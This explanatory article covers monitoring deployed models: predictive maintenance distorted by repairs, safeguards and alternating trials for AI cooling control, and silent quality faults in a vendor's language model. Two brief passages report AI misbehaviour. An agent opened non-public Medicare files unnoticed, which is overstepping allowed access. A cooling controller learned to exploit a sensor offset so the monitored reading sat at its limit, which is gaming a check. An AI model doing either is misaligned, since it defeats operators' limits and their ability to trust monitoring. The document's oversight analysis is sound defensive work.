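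A model can also look accurate because decisions based on it cause the harm it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although they would have benefited most from it. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUC rises. Similarly, if a power company stops servicing transformers that its model predicts will fail soon, more of them will fail and the model will seem to have been right.

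### What crews find at the repair

When a crew opens a flagged machine, it can record the damage it finds. This evidence is available immediately and remains after the repair. If most of the 100 flagged machines have cracked or badly worn parts, the model is finding damaged machines, however many later fail.

Damage is not the same as failure, because some worn parts would have lasted for years. Records from before the company had the model can help to convert one into the other. Suppose they show that 95% of machines with severe damage failed within a year, 60% of those with moderate damage and 15% of those with none. If crews find severe damage in 70 of the flagged machines, moderate damage in 20 and none in 10, the expected number of failures is

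70 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.15 = 80

This works only if crews grade damage consistently. A crew that knows why it was sent may be more likely to grade a part as worn, just as a sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order the tests that define sepsis. The company can reduce this bias by asking someone who hasn't seen the model's score to grade photographs of the parts.

Crews also need to open some machines that the model did not flag, because inspecting only flagged machines can leave the model's missed faults uncounted. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and it is also why utilities need random theft inspections. Scheduled overhauls can supply many of the extra machine inspections at little cost.

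### Delaying some repairs

An operator can measure a model's precision directly by leaving some flagged machines alone. The safest time to do this is before the model goes live, when nobody yet relies on it. Tufts ran Epic's revised model silently, so its alerts could not change what happened to patients. In 2021, Wong and colleagues left out the stays that were eligible for alerts, which served the same purpose. But a silent trial can't detect a decline that begins after the model goes live.

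After that, the operator would have to withhold some alerts at random. Ansari and colleagues call this a perpetual or recurring randomised trial and object that it may endanger patients once staff depend on the alerts. The objection is just as strong for a transformer whose failure could start a fire or cut power to a hospital, but much weaker for a cooling fan or a pump with a working spare.

A trial on a few machines can show whether precision is nearer 80% or 8%. If the company leaves five randomly chosen machines unrepaired for the year and the true precision is 80%, at least three will fail about 94% of the time. If it is 8%, at least three will fail less than 0.5% of the time. The result applies only to the kind of machine in the trial, so a trial on five pumps provides little evidence about transformers.

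Many companies could use unavoidable repair delays to check how precise their models are. Suppose that crews can repair only ten of the 100 flagged machines a week, so the average machine waits four and a half weeks. If 80 of the machines would have failed over the year, at an even rate, about seven will fail during the wait. If only eight would have failed, the company should expect fewer than one failure during the wait. Crews normally repair the worst machines first, which leaves the healthier ones in the queue and makes the model look less precise. The company could repair the dangerous cases at once and the rest in random order.

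### Monitoring what would have happened

An operator that can't delay repairs can try to estimate what would have happened without them. The simplest approach is to look only at machines that crews left alone, but these are mostly the ones with low scores, so their average is a poor guide to the whole fleet.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that untreated cases can still reveal a decline in performance if the monitor compares cases with the same predicted risk. For machines, the monitor would check whether about 30% of unrepaired machines with a predicted risk of 30% fail. This comparison is valid if the decision to repair depends only on the score and other recorded facts.

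Engineers often have reasons that nobody records, such as an odd noise. The method still works if these reasons bias the results by the same amount over time:

E[*Y*(0) | *q*] − E[*Y*(0) | *q*, not repaired] = *h*(*q*)

Here *Y*(0) is 1 if the machine would fail without repair and 0 otherwise, E is an average, *q* is the predicted risk, and *h*(*q*) is a gap that may depend on *q* but not on the date. Suppose engineers repair the noisiest machines among those with a predicted risk of 30%, and 20% of the rest fail. If the failure rate among the unrepaired machines later rises to 35% while the engineers' habits stay the same, the underlying risk has risen by 15 percentage points too. If the engineers have become worse at hearing signs of trouble, the same rise could occur with no change in the model's accuracy.

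Feng and colleagues built a version of the CUSUM test for this comparison and applied it to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The test raised an alarm about the fixed calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while one they kept retraining stayed accurate. They advise developers to use separate data for retraining and monitoring, because otherwise past outcomes influence both the model and the test of it.

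They also simulated how too much trust in a model can delay detection. If crews repair 98 of every 100 flagged machines, an analyst can check the warnings only against the two left unrepaired. Collecting 20 such cases takes 1,000 warnings.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) added in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a team must first decide what to detect. Their example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can arrange a follow-up appointment. A team could monitor the average precision, the precision in each group of patients, or whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The average is the easiest to explain. The test for extreme risks is the strictest and reacts to smaller changes, but it may raise an alarm over a tiny group or a flaw that the model had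 from the start. For each option, the team must also choose between records of ordinary care and data from patients whose treatment it assigns at random.

These tests signal a change but don't measure its size. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that does:

true precision = observed precision − *C*/*a*

where *a* is the share of machines that the model flags and *C* is the change in the whole fleet's failure rate that the model has caused. In the example, repairs prevented 72 failures among 1,000 machines, so *C* = −0.072. With *a* = 0.1, the true precision is 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80.

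*C* depends on how many failures the repairs prevent, which nobody observes. The corrected precision is 58% if engineers believe that 100 repairs prevent 50 failures, and 93% if they believe that the repairs prevent 85. They can estimate the number by comparing repaired machines with similar unrepaired ones, but only if they have recorded everything that influenced both the repair and the failure, and no test can confirm that they have. The correction worked well in simulations, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet shown that it works in a hospital. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

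### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without any outcomes. *Suitability Filter* (2025) calls this unsupervised accuracy estimation. One common version uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns. If they are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of machines with a predicted risk of 80% would fail without repair, the expected precision is the average predicted risk of the flagged machines:

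estimated precision = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted risk of machine *i* and *n* is the number of flagged machines. An operator can calculate this on the day of the warnings, before a single machine has failed or a crew has repaired one.

The estimated precision can reflect some kinds of data drift. If a heatwave produces unfamiliar readings and the average predicted risk of the flagged machines falls from 80% to 60%, the estimated precision falls too. The lower estimate is reliable only if the predicted probabilities are still accurate in such heat.

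The same idea is appealing where there are no measurements. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) considers a model that learns from one turbine and predicts emissions for others that have no emissions measurements. It reviews methods that train a separate confidence score to recognise likely errors, which can work better than using the model's raw probabilities. But such a score learns from known errors on old data, so it can also be wrong when a new turbine behaves differently.

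*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that confidence-based estimates fail under concept drift, when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose the power company switches to a lubricant that breaks down at temperatures the model rates as low-risk. The sensor readings stay the same, so the predicted risks do too. They still add up to 80 failures among the flagged machines and 20 among the other 900, which implies that the model catches 80% of all failures. If 60 of the unflagged machines will now fail, it catches only 57%, but the estimate stays at 80%.

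Operators therefore have to check the probabilities against real outcomes from time to time, but repairs distort those outcomes. If the company recalibrated its model on the raw failure record, a correct risk estimate of 80% would become 8%. For flagged machines, findings from repairs are a better basis for recalibration. For unflagged ones, the company can count failures, since no repair has prevented them. In the lubricant example, it should see about 15 failures in the first three months, when the model predicts 5.

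## Automatic control of data-centre cooling

A data centre can run its cooling under AI control one day and under ordinary control the next, which makes it possible to measure what the AI system contributes. A power company can't make as close a comparison when it repairs a transformer, because it can't also leave the same transformer unrepaired. Even so, few published results on AI-controlled cooling come from this kind of test.

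Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Air units on the server floor blow cold air past the servers and pass the heat to water. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, and outdoor cooling towers then cool the water. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that cooling typically takes 30% to 40% of the energy in a large data centre. Conventional software normally controls the cooling equipment. Engineers write rules for how many machines should run and give each machine a setpoint, which is a target such as a water temperature.

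### From recommendations to direct control

Google's first system only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted power usage effectiveness:

PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by the computing equipment

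Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could rule out settings that would break operating limits. Staff decided whether to follow the recommendations.

Google tested the system in a live data centre by switching it on and off. Google reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, 10 MW of computing comes with 1.2 MW of overhead, so a 15% cut in overhead would save 0.18 MW, or 1.6% of the site's total use. The published graph covers a single test day, which Evans and Gao call typical.

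Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In 2018 Google therefore let a new version control the equipment directly at several data centres, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

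1. The system reads the sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from many combinations of settings.
3. The system discards combinations that would break a limit and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The local control system checks the chosen settings again and applies them.

Gamble and Gao measured the savings in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. The improvement over records from before AI control grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Other changes since those records could also have contributed, such as cleaning the heat exchangers, which makes chillers more efficient.

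### Trials outside Google

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar system on two chiller plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions based on the results of earlier ones. Every five minutes, this system used 50 sensor values to choose 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. It retrained every day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as evidence that the method works in commercial cooling, but notes that they were two experiments, not a lasting rollout.

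In the most substantial recent trial, Zhan and colleagues ran their controller for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 at a commercial data centre in China. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the air units in two server rooms.

| System | Reported saving | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 40% | Cooling energy | Same site with recommendations off |
| Google, 2018 | 12%, later about 30% | Energy per ton of cooling | Records from before AI control |
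| University, 2022 | 9% | Chiller-plant energy | Ordinary control on alternate days |
| Mixed-use building, 2022 | 13% | Chiller-plant energy | Ordinary control on alternate days |
| Chinese data centre, 2024 | 14–21% | Air units' energy relative to servers' energy | Ordinary control at similar server loads |

These percentages measure different things. In one of the Chinese server rooms, the air units used 6.0% as much energy as the servers under ordinary control and 4.85% with every unit under AI control. This cut the air units' energy use by 20%, a saving equal to only about 1.2% of the servers' consumption. The controller also tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly wider, which could have increased the load on the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found that the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the arriving water stayed about the same, but this check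 covered only two days in each room and did not include the chillers' electricity use.

According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), operators may learn little from reported savings about what they could achieve at their own sites, yet the industry still cites Google's savings figure from 2016.

### What each safeguard catches

The first safeguard is an estimate of uncertainty. Google's system drops any action in which it has low confidence. Luo and colleagues estimated confidence with ten neural networks of the same design but with different random starting weights. If the ten disagree, the plant is probably in a state that the training data barely cover. Their system rejects an action if

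μ + σ > *u*

where μ is the average prediction for some quantity, σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and *u* is the upper limit. If the supply water must stay below 45°F (7.2°C), the average prediction is 44.6°F and σ is 0.6°F, the system rejects the action. This catches unfamiliar weather and loads, but not an error that all ten networks share, such as one from a sensor that read wrongly throughout the training period.

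Google's system also uses operating limits, which official guidance recommends. It checks each action against limits that data-centre staff have set, and the local controller then checks it against its own. The first check catches a command that would save energy by leaving the permitted range. The second can also catch an out-of-range command caused by a bug in the cloud software or by corruption in transit. Neither check detects an incorrect limit, and both can miss a dangerous temperature if they rely on the same faulty sensor.

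Limits on commands are easier to enforce than limits on results. A system can guarantee that it never sets a chiller above 52°F, but it can keep the supply water below 45°F only if its predictions are right. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on commands and 24 on results. Facility managers had never had to write such rules down exactly, and some of them conflicted, leaving no permitted action.

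In that case the automatic fallback returned the plant to its ordinary rules. The fallback also took over if a result broke its limit by more than a set tolerance, so it caught wrong predictions after the fact. In Google's system, the cloud and the plant communicate constantly, which should also reveal a lost connection. Fallbacks are useful evidence for a monitor too. Luo and colleagues discovered some faults in their data only because the AI system had lost control of the plant.

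A gradual handover keeps the fallback from causing new problems. If the AI system has been running the water at 47°F and the ordinary rules set it to 42°F, an immediate switch could make several chillers work at full power at once. Zhan and colleagues also smoothed their controller's everyday commands by averaging each one with the previous four. At one command every five minutes, a sudden change takes 20 minutes to reach its full size. This averaging protects the equipment but slows the response to an emergency.

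Human override is for problems that no rule covers, such as a strange noise from a pump or a planned repair. At Google, staff can leave AI control at any time. In the commercial trials, both the developers and Trane, which supplied the building controls, could switch the AI system off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. An override doesn't help with a silent error, because somebody has to notice the error first.

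### Safe but wasteful

A controller can waste energy without breaking any temperature limit by making water colder than the servers need. A plant that uses 1,000 kW when 900 kW would be enough wastes 876 MWh a year without triggering an alarm. Detecting this waste requires knowing the lowest power that would have been enough, and nobody knows that figure. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the plant that Luo and colleagues describe had about 10 million combinations of settings before they applied the limits, and the best combination changes with the weather and the load.

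In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues ran three versions of a controller on a Google server floor for about a day each. The versions differed only in the data used to train their models: three hours of deliberate random changes, a week of routine records, or three hours in which a controller always chose the settings that looked best at the time. All three kept temperatures and air pressures near their targets most of the time. The table shows the cost of fan power and water in comparable conditions.

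| Arriving water | Server load | Random changes | Routine records | Always "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |

The most expensive version cost 18% to 31% more than the cheapest, but a display of temperatures and pressures would have shown little wrong with it. The waste was apparent only by comparison with the other two versions.

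A model can make accurate predictions without preventing waste. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticises studies for reporting how well a model forecasts without measuring the energy it saves. Efficiency ratios such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total energy divided by the energy used by computing equipment, can also mislead. Suppose a controller at a site with 10 MW of computing saves 0.1 MW by slowing the room's fans, but the warmer air makes the servers' own fans use 0.2 MW more. Because server fans count as computing equipment, PUE improves from 1.12 to 1.11 even though total consumption rises from 11.2 to 11.3 MW. An operator therefore has to track total energy as well as PUE.

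### Alternating AI and ordinary control

The operator can at least find out whether the AI system beats the ordinary rules. A simple comparison of averages won't do, because cooling takes more energy on hot days and when the servers or the building give off more heat. In this invented example, the AI system saves exactly 10% in every hour but happens to run mostly in cool weather:

| | Power in cool hours | Power in warm hours | Share of cool hours | Average power |
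|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 500 kW | 800 kW | 30% | 710 kW |
| AI control | 450 kW | 720 kW | 70% | 531 kW |

Based on the averages, the AI system seems to save 25%. If the shares of cool hours were swapped, it would seem to use 8% more than ordinary control.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by alternating the two controllers daily for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week within a fortnight. They discarded the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still reacting to the previous controller's settings. They then grouped the remaining hours by cooling load and by wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity and determines how well a cooling tower works. They compared the controllers within each group and averaged the differences, giving more weight to conditions that occurred more often.

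Matching can reveal differences that don't show in the raw averages. In the experiment by Lazic and colleagues, the version trained on random changes and the one trained on routine records had nearly the same average cost, at 115.9 and 116.6 respectively. In comparable conditions, the first was 3% to 11% cheaper, as the earlier table shows.

Some problems remain even with daily alternation. If the AI system lets a building warm up just before a handover, the ordinary controller has to remove that heat during the two hours that the analysis leaves out. Luo and colleagues also saved most in cool weather and at low loads, and they ran their tests in months when the weather was changing between warm and cool, so the saving over a full year with a hot summer could be smaller. But they had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand, so the saving over a typical, poorly tuned plant could be larger.

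In their longest comparison, Zhan and colleagues ran the AI controller for 14 days in June 2024 and ordinary control for the next 14, instead of alternating daily. They then compared hours with similar server loads, and the AI controller did better at every load. Weather probably matters less than it would for a chiller plant, because the measurement covers only indoor air units. But any other change at the start of July would have affected only one of the two periods.

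How long a test takes depends on how much energy use varies after matching. If it still varies by 10% from day today, running each controller for 45 days measures the saving to within about 2 percentage points (one standard error), which is enough to establish a saving of 9%. Measuring it to within 1 point would take 200 days with each controller.

An operator can run such a test permanently by using the ordinary rules on one randomly chosen day in ten. If the AI system saves 10%, the test raises energy use by about 1%, and a year of testing measures the saving to within about 2 percentage points. The test also regularly confirms that the fallback still works. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a shadow mode as a stage before live control, in which the AI system's commands are logged but not carried out. This carries less risk but can't replace the test, because nobody can measure the energy those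 commands would have used.

### Checking the sensors against physics

All of this depends on sensors, which drift. Luo and colleagues compared the temperature of water leaving a chiller with the temperature in the pipe it feeds. When only one chiller is running, the two readings should be nearly the same, but they often differed. The readings jumped after the chillers' sensors were recalibrated.

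A heat balance can expose such errors without any reference to past behaviour. The heat that the water carries away is

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*

where *m* is the flow of water, *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.2 kJ) and Δ*T* is how much warmer the water is when it leaves the server room than when it arrives. If 50 kg of water flows through each second and warms by 5°C, then *Q* = 50 × 4.2 × 5 = 1,050 kW. The servers' electricity meters should show about the same figure, apart from small amounts of heat from fans, lights and walls.

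Suppose that the sensor on the outgoing water reads one degree too high. The apparent difference is then 6°C and *Q* comes to 1,260 kW, which is 20% more heat than the servers release. This 210 kW gap is easier to notice than a display that shows 21°C instead of 20°C. The operator should average the readings over an hour or more, because the room stores some heat when the load changes. It can also run the CUSUM test on the daily gap to detect slow drift. Retraining may gradually fit a demand model to a meter error, but it does not affect this check, which relies on the heat capacity of water.

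The gap alone doesn't show which instrument is wrong, since a flow meter that reads 20% too high produces the same result. Staff can tell the two faults apart by reducing the flow until the water warms by 10°C. A one-degree sensor error then shifts the result by only 10%, while the flow meter's error remains at 20%. The balance also can't reveal an error when both temperature sensors read one degree too high, because the difference between them is still correct. Comparing each sensor with a neighbouring one, as Luo and colleagues did, can reveal this error.

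Sensor drift can make a plant look more efficient than it is. If the measured cooling is 20% too high, the plant appears to use 17% less electricity per ton of cooling, and a comparison with old records would show a false saving. Alternating the controllers daily gives some protection because both run with the same faulty sensor, but the error cancels out only if both produce about the same temperature difference.

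An AI system can also learn to work around a bad sensor. In one of the commercial trials, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which had a limit of 45°F. The system learned to set the chillers to 47°F, and the main sensor then showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if the chillers' sensors were correct, the water was warmer than the limit allowed. If they were wrong and somebody later recalibrated them, a setting of 47°F would produce water at 47°F. A model that retrains daily on all past data would adjust to the recalibration slowly, because one day adds only about 300 records to the roughly 10,000 from each earlier month.

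*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) calls for explicit plausibility checks of this kind, along with cautious estimates of what a different setting would have achieved. The reliability of those estimates is limited by the quality of the records used to make them, which is poor when the records come from ordinary operation.

### How a controller narrows its own data

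If the rules always run two pumps in hot weather, the records cannot show whether the extra electricity went into the second pump or into dealing with the heat. Luo and colleagues had this problem because many settings never changed in their historical data. Their early models predicted energy use accurately from the weather and other conditions, but they ignored the settings and so were useless for choosing them.

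To find such models, the researchers tested whether predictions changed in the right direction. At a low load of about 200 tons, for example, two chillers use more power than one, while at 800 tons they use less. A good model should predict this when an engineer changes only the number of chillers in the input. The researchers combined a few dozen such relationships into a score and relied on it more than on ordinary prediction error when deciding whether to deploy a model. They also stopped training on records from the ordinary controller, although they had about ten times as many of these as records from the AI system.

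An AI controller can create the same problem for itself. If it wrongly predicts that colder water from the cooling towers will waste energy, it never tries colder water and so never collects the data that would correct the prediction. In the experiment by Lazic and colleagues, the version trained on settings that always looked best was the most expensive of the three, while three hours of random changes were more useful than a week of routine records. Electricity-theft models have the same weakness when they are trained only on inspections they selected.

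The remedy is to vary the settings deliberately within safe limits. Lazic and colleagues changed each fan and valve by a small random amount every 30 seconds, inside a range that past operation had shown to be safe. Luo and colleagues made 5% of decisions exploratory, or about 14 a day. If exploratory settings use 5% more energy than the usual ones, exploration adds only 0.25% to consumption. But their system explored only settings that looked promising, so it might still not test a setting that it wrongly rated as very wasteful. Lazic and colleagues stopped their random changes after the first few hours, and noted that a controller in long-term use might need more of them as equipment drifts or rare conditions arise.

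## Degraded answers from a vendor's language model in 2025

Engineers can check a cooling sensor against the heat that the servers release, but they have no such check for a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word). The model also often runs on a vendor's servers, where its users cannot inspect it. For weeks in August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic. Anthropic explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

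Grid operators and nuclear plants have also begun to use language models, and few vendors have described this kind of error in such detail. The incident itself was not an infrastructure failure. Claude is a general service with millions of users, and the account mentions no power company or hospital.

### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Start | End | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
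| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix released from 4 to 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Out-of-place characters and code errors | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Most likely token dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

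The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made the problem much worse, and it peaked on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of users affected was far higher than the share of requests misrouted because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted.

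The risk also varied by cloud platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault was a configuration error on servers with TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The third fault came from a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. A compiler bug made the shortcut return completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

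### Why users noticed first

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first, but none of this revealed the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change its score. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. After later complaints, the company suspected that the third fault also affected Opus 3.

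The reports were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's server change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

The investigation began about three weeks after the first fault, and the first fix for that fault came about a month after it. In a status notice on 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced mitigations for every cause and said it saw no ongoing issues. The routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, so a customer who relied on the notice could have stopped checking too early.

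Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method and added a test for unexpected characters before each release. It developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service, where the routing fault had occurred. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

Detection can take even longer when an AI system acts by itself. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in June 2026, and no one noticed until August.

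### Uses in grid control and nuclear plants

Owners of power lines and power stations must ask the grid operator before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. In 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, began a pilot in which a language-model tool called Genie, made by the vendor OATI, looks for anomalies in these requests and suggests next steps. Genie finds relevant past requests and procedures and cites them in its answers. CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that staff would continue to make the final decisions.

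Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a conference panel, that the tool was in regular use by 2026. Every night it analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, before human reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and can override the tool. Khuhro reports time savings but no error rate. When asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the results with classical methods, validating each use and region separately, and keeping people as a second line of defence. The panel also opposed updating a model automatically from live grid data.

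At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, staff use a tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search technical documents. Maureen Zawalick of PG&E, which runs the plant, called it a "copilot", not a "decision-maker", in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). The tool's summaries may contain errors, but workers can check them against the original documents, which stay unchanged. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said that workers can return to the old search methods if the tool fails to find something. That fallback works only if they notice the failure, and a search that finds three of four relevant reports can look complete.

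In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry groups released a similar assistant, NIVA, to the groups' member plants, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, had taken part in a six-month pilot, World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports. NIVA's answers contain citations that plant staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to US regulators during the pilot, Austin (2026) labelled all screenshots "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". An oversight committee for the project includes several plant operators.

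These tools mostly find and summarise information, and official guidance limits the use of language models in safety decisions, as a later section explains. Some proposed uses come closer to such decisions. At Ontario Power Generation, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested a model that sorts reports of problems at nuclear stations by whether they are related to safety, to help the people who do this by hand.

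Operators have published little about how often their tools are wrong. The nuclear industry had no standard test for them in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025), and the vendor Atomic Canyon agreed that year to develop one with Idaho National Laboratory. A vendor that helps write a test can also tune its product to pass it, so plants would still need their own test questions. The consultancy ScottMadden counted more than 60 AI deployments across US nuclear plants in *AI in Nuclear Operations*, and roughly 60% of them were in active use without any quantified operating benefit. Plants that haven't measured a tool's benefits may not have measured its errors either.

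### Why an operator may see neither a fault nor an update

When an operator's software sends a question to a vendor's model, it receives text and a code confirming that the request succeeded. The code doesn't indicate whether the answer is good, and the operator can't see which server produced the answer or what software chose the tokens. Answers also vary by chance, so one odd reply is weak evidence that the service has degraded.

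A vendor can also change the model without telling its customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes complaints from March 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had begun to write code and follow instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on developer forums revealed the change after about a week. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but these include the British Post Office's accounting software, so the figure is a poor guide to language models. Even announced updates can arrive faster than customers can test them. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and checking new features before they go live.

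An operator can avoid unannounced updates by running its own copy of a model. Diablo Canyon does this on computers at the plant, so sensitive documents also stay on site. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a tool for control-room alarms that also runs on local computers. CAISO's tool runs in OATI's data centres, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, so CAISO would probably depend on OATI to tell it about changes. A local copy can still have faults, because it needs a compiler and software to choose tokens, and both contributed to the third Claude fault.

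### Version records and fixed test questions

The easiest step is to save the model's exact version with every answer, along with the instructions it received, the settings, the platform and the version of the document collection it searched. If the vendor offers dated versions, the operator can keep using one until it has tested the next. Neither step would have caught the Claude faults, which were in the servers and software around the model. But the saved details let staff rule out an update as the cause when answers get worse, and recording the time of each request helps the vendor trace the fault.

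A second check is to ask the model every day a fixed set of questions with known answers. A grid operator could use old maintenance requests, including some that would have taken two lines out of service when the grid needed at least one of them. A nuclear plant could use questions whose answers are in a particular paragraph of a regulation. Because the questions stay the same, harder questions can't explain a lower score.

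The 2025 faults suggest how to run such a test. The questions should reach the model through the same platform as real work, since the misrouting rate differed so much between platforms. Each question should start a new conversation, because one long conversation might stay on a healthy server throughout. Staff should ask each question several times to catch intermittent faults like the third one.

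The operator should keep the questions private so that the vendor can't tune the model to them. It should also add new questions as the work changes and keep enough old ones for comparison.

Software can apply simpler checks to every answer, flagging foreign characters in an English reply, a citation to a document that doesn't exist, or a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited document. These checks won't catch a misreading of a genuine document.

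### How many real answers to grade

Test questions can't cover everything staff ask, so people also have to grade a random sample of real answers. As with theft inspections, the sample must include cases the tool did not flag. If Genie reviewed 500 requests each night, flagged 25 and missed 5 faulty ones among the other 475, checking 20 random unflagged requests a night would find a faulty one about every five nights.

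Detecting a small decline takes many graded answers. For a model that classified events during nuclear plant shutdowns, *A knowledge informed large language model framework* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 95.1%. If the accuracy of such a tool fell from 95% to 92%, it would make 80 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 50. The number of answers to grade in each period, before and after the fall, is about

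*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance), and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power). The result is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,056

The operator therefore needs about 1,050 graded answers from each period. At ten a day, that takes 15 weeks per period. Khuhro estimates that analysts spend roughly 40 hours reviewing each day's 700 or so new outage requests, or 3.4 minutes per request. At that pace, grading one period's answers would take about 60 hours.

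An operator that has already graded enough answers to know the old accuracy almost exactly needs to grade only about 480 new ones. Asking the same questions before and after is also more efficient. If 4% of the questions go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by the same three points, and about 430 questions are enough to detect the drop.

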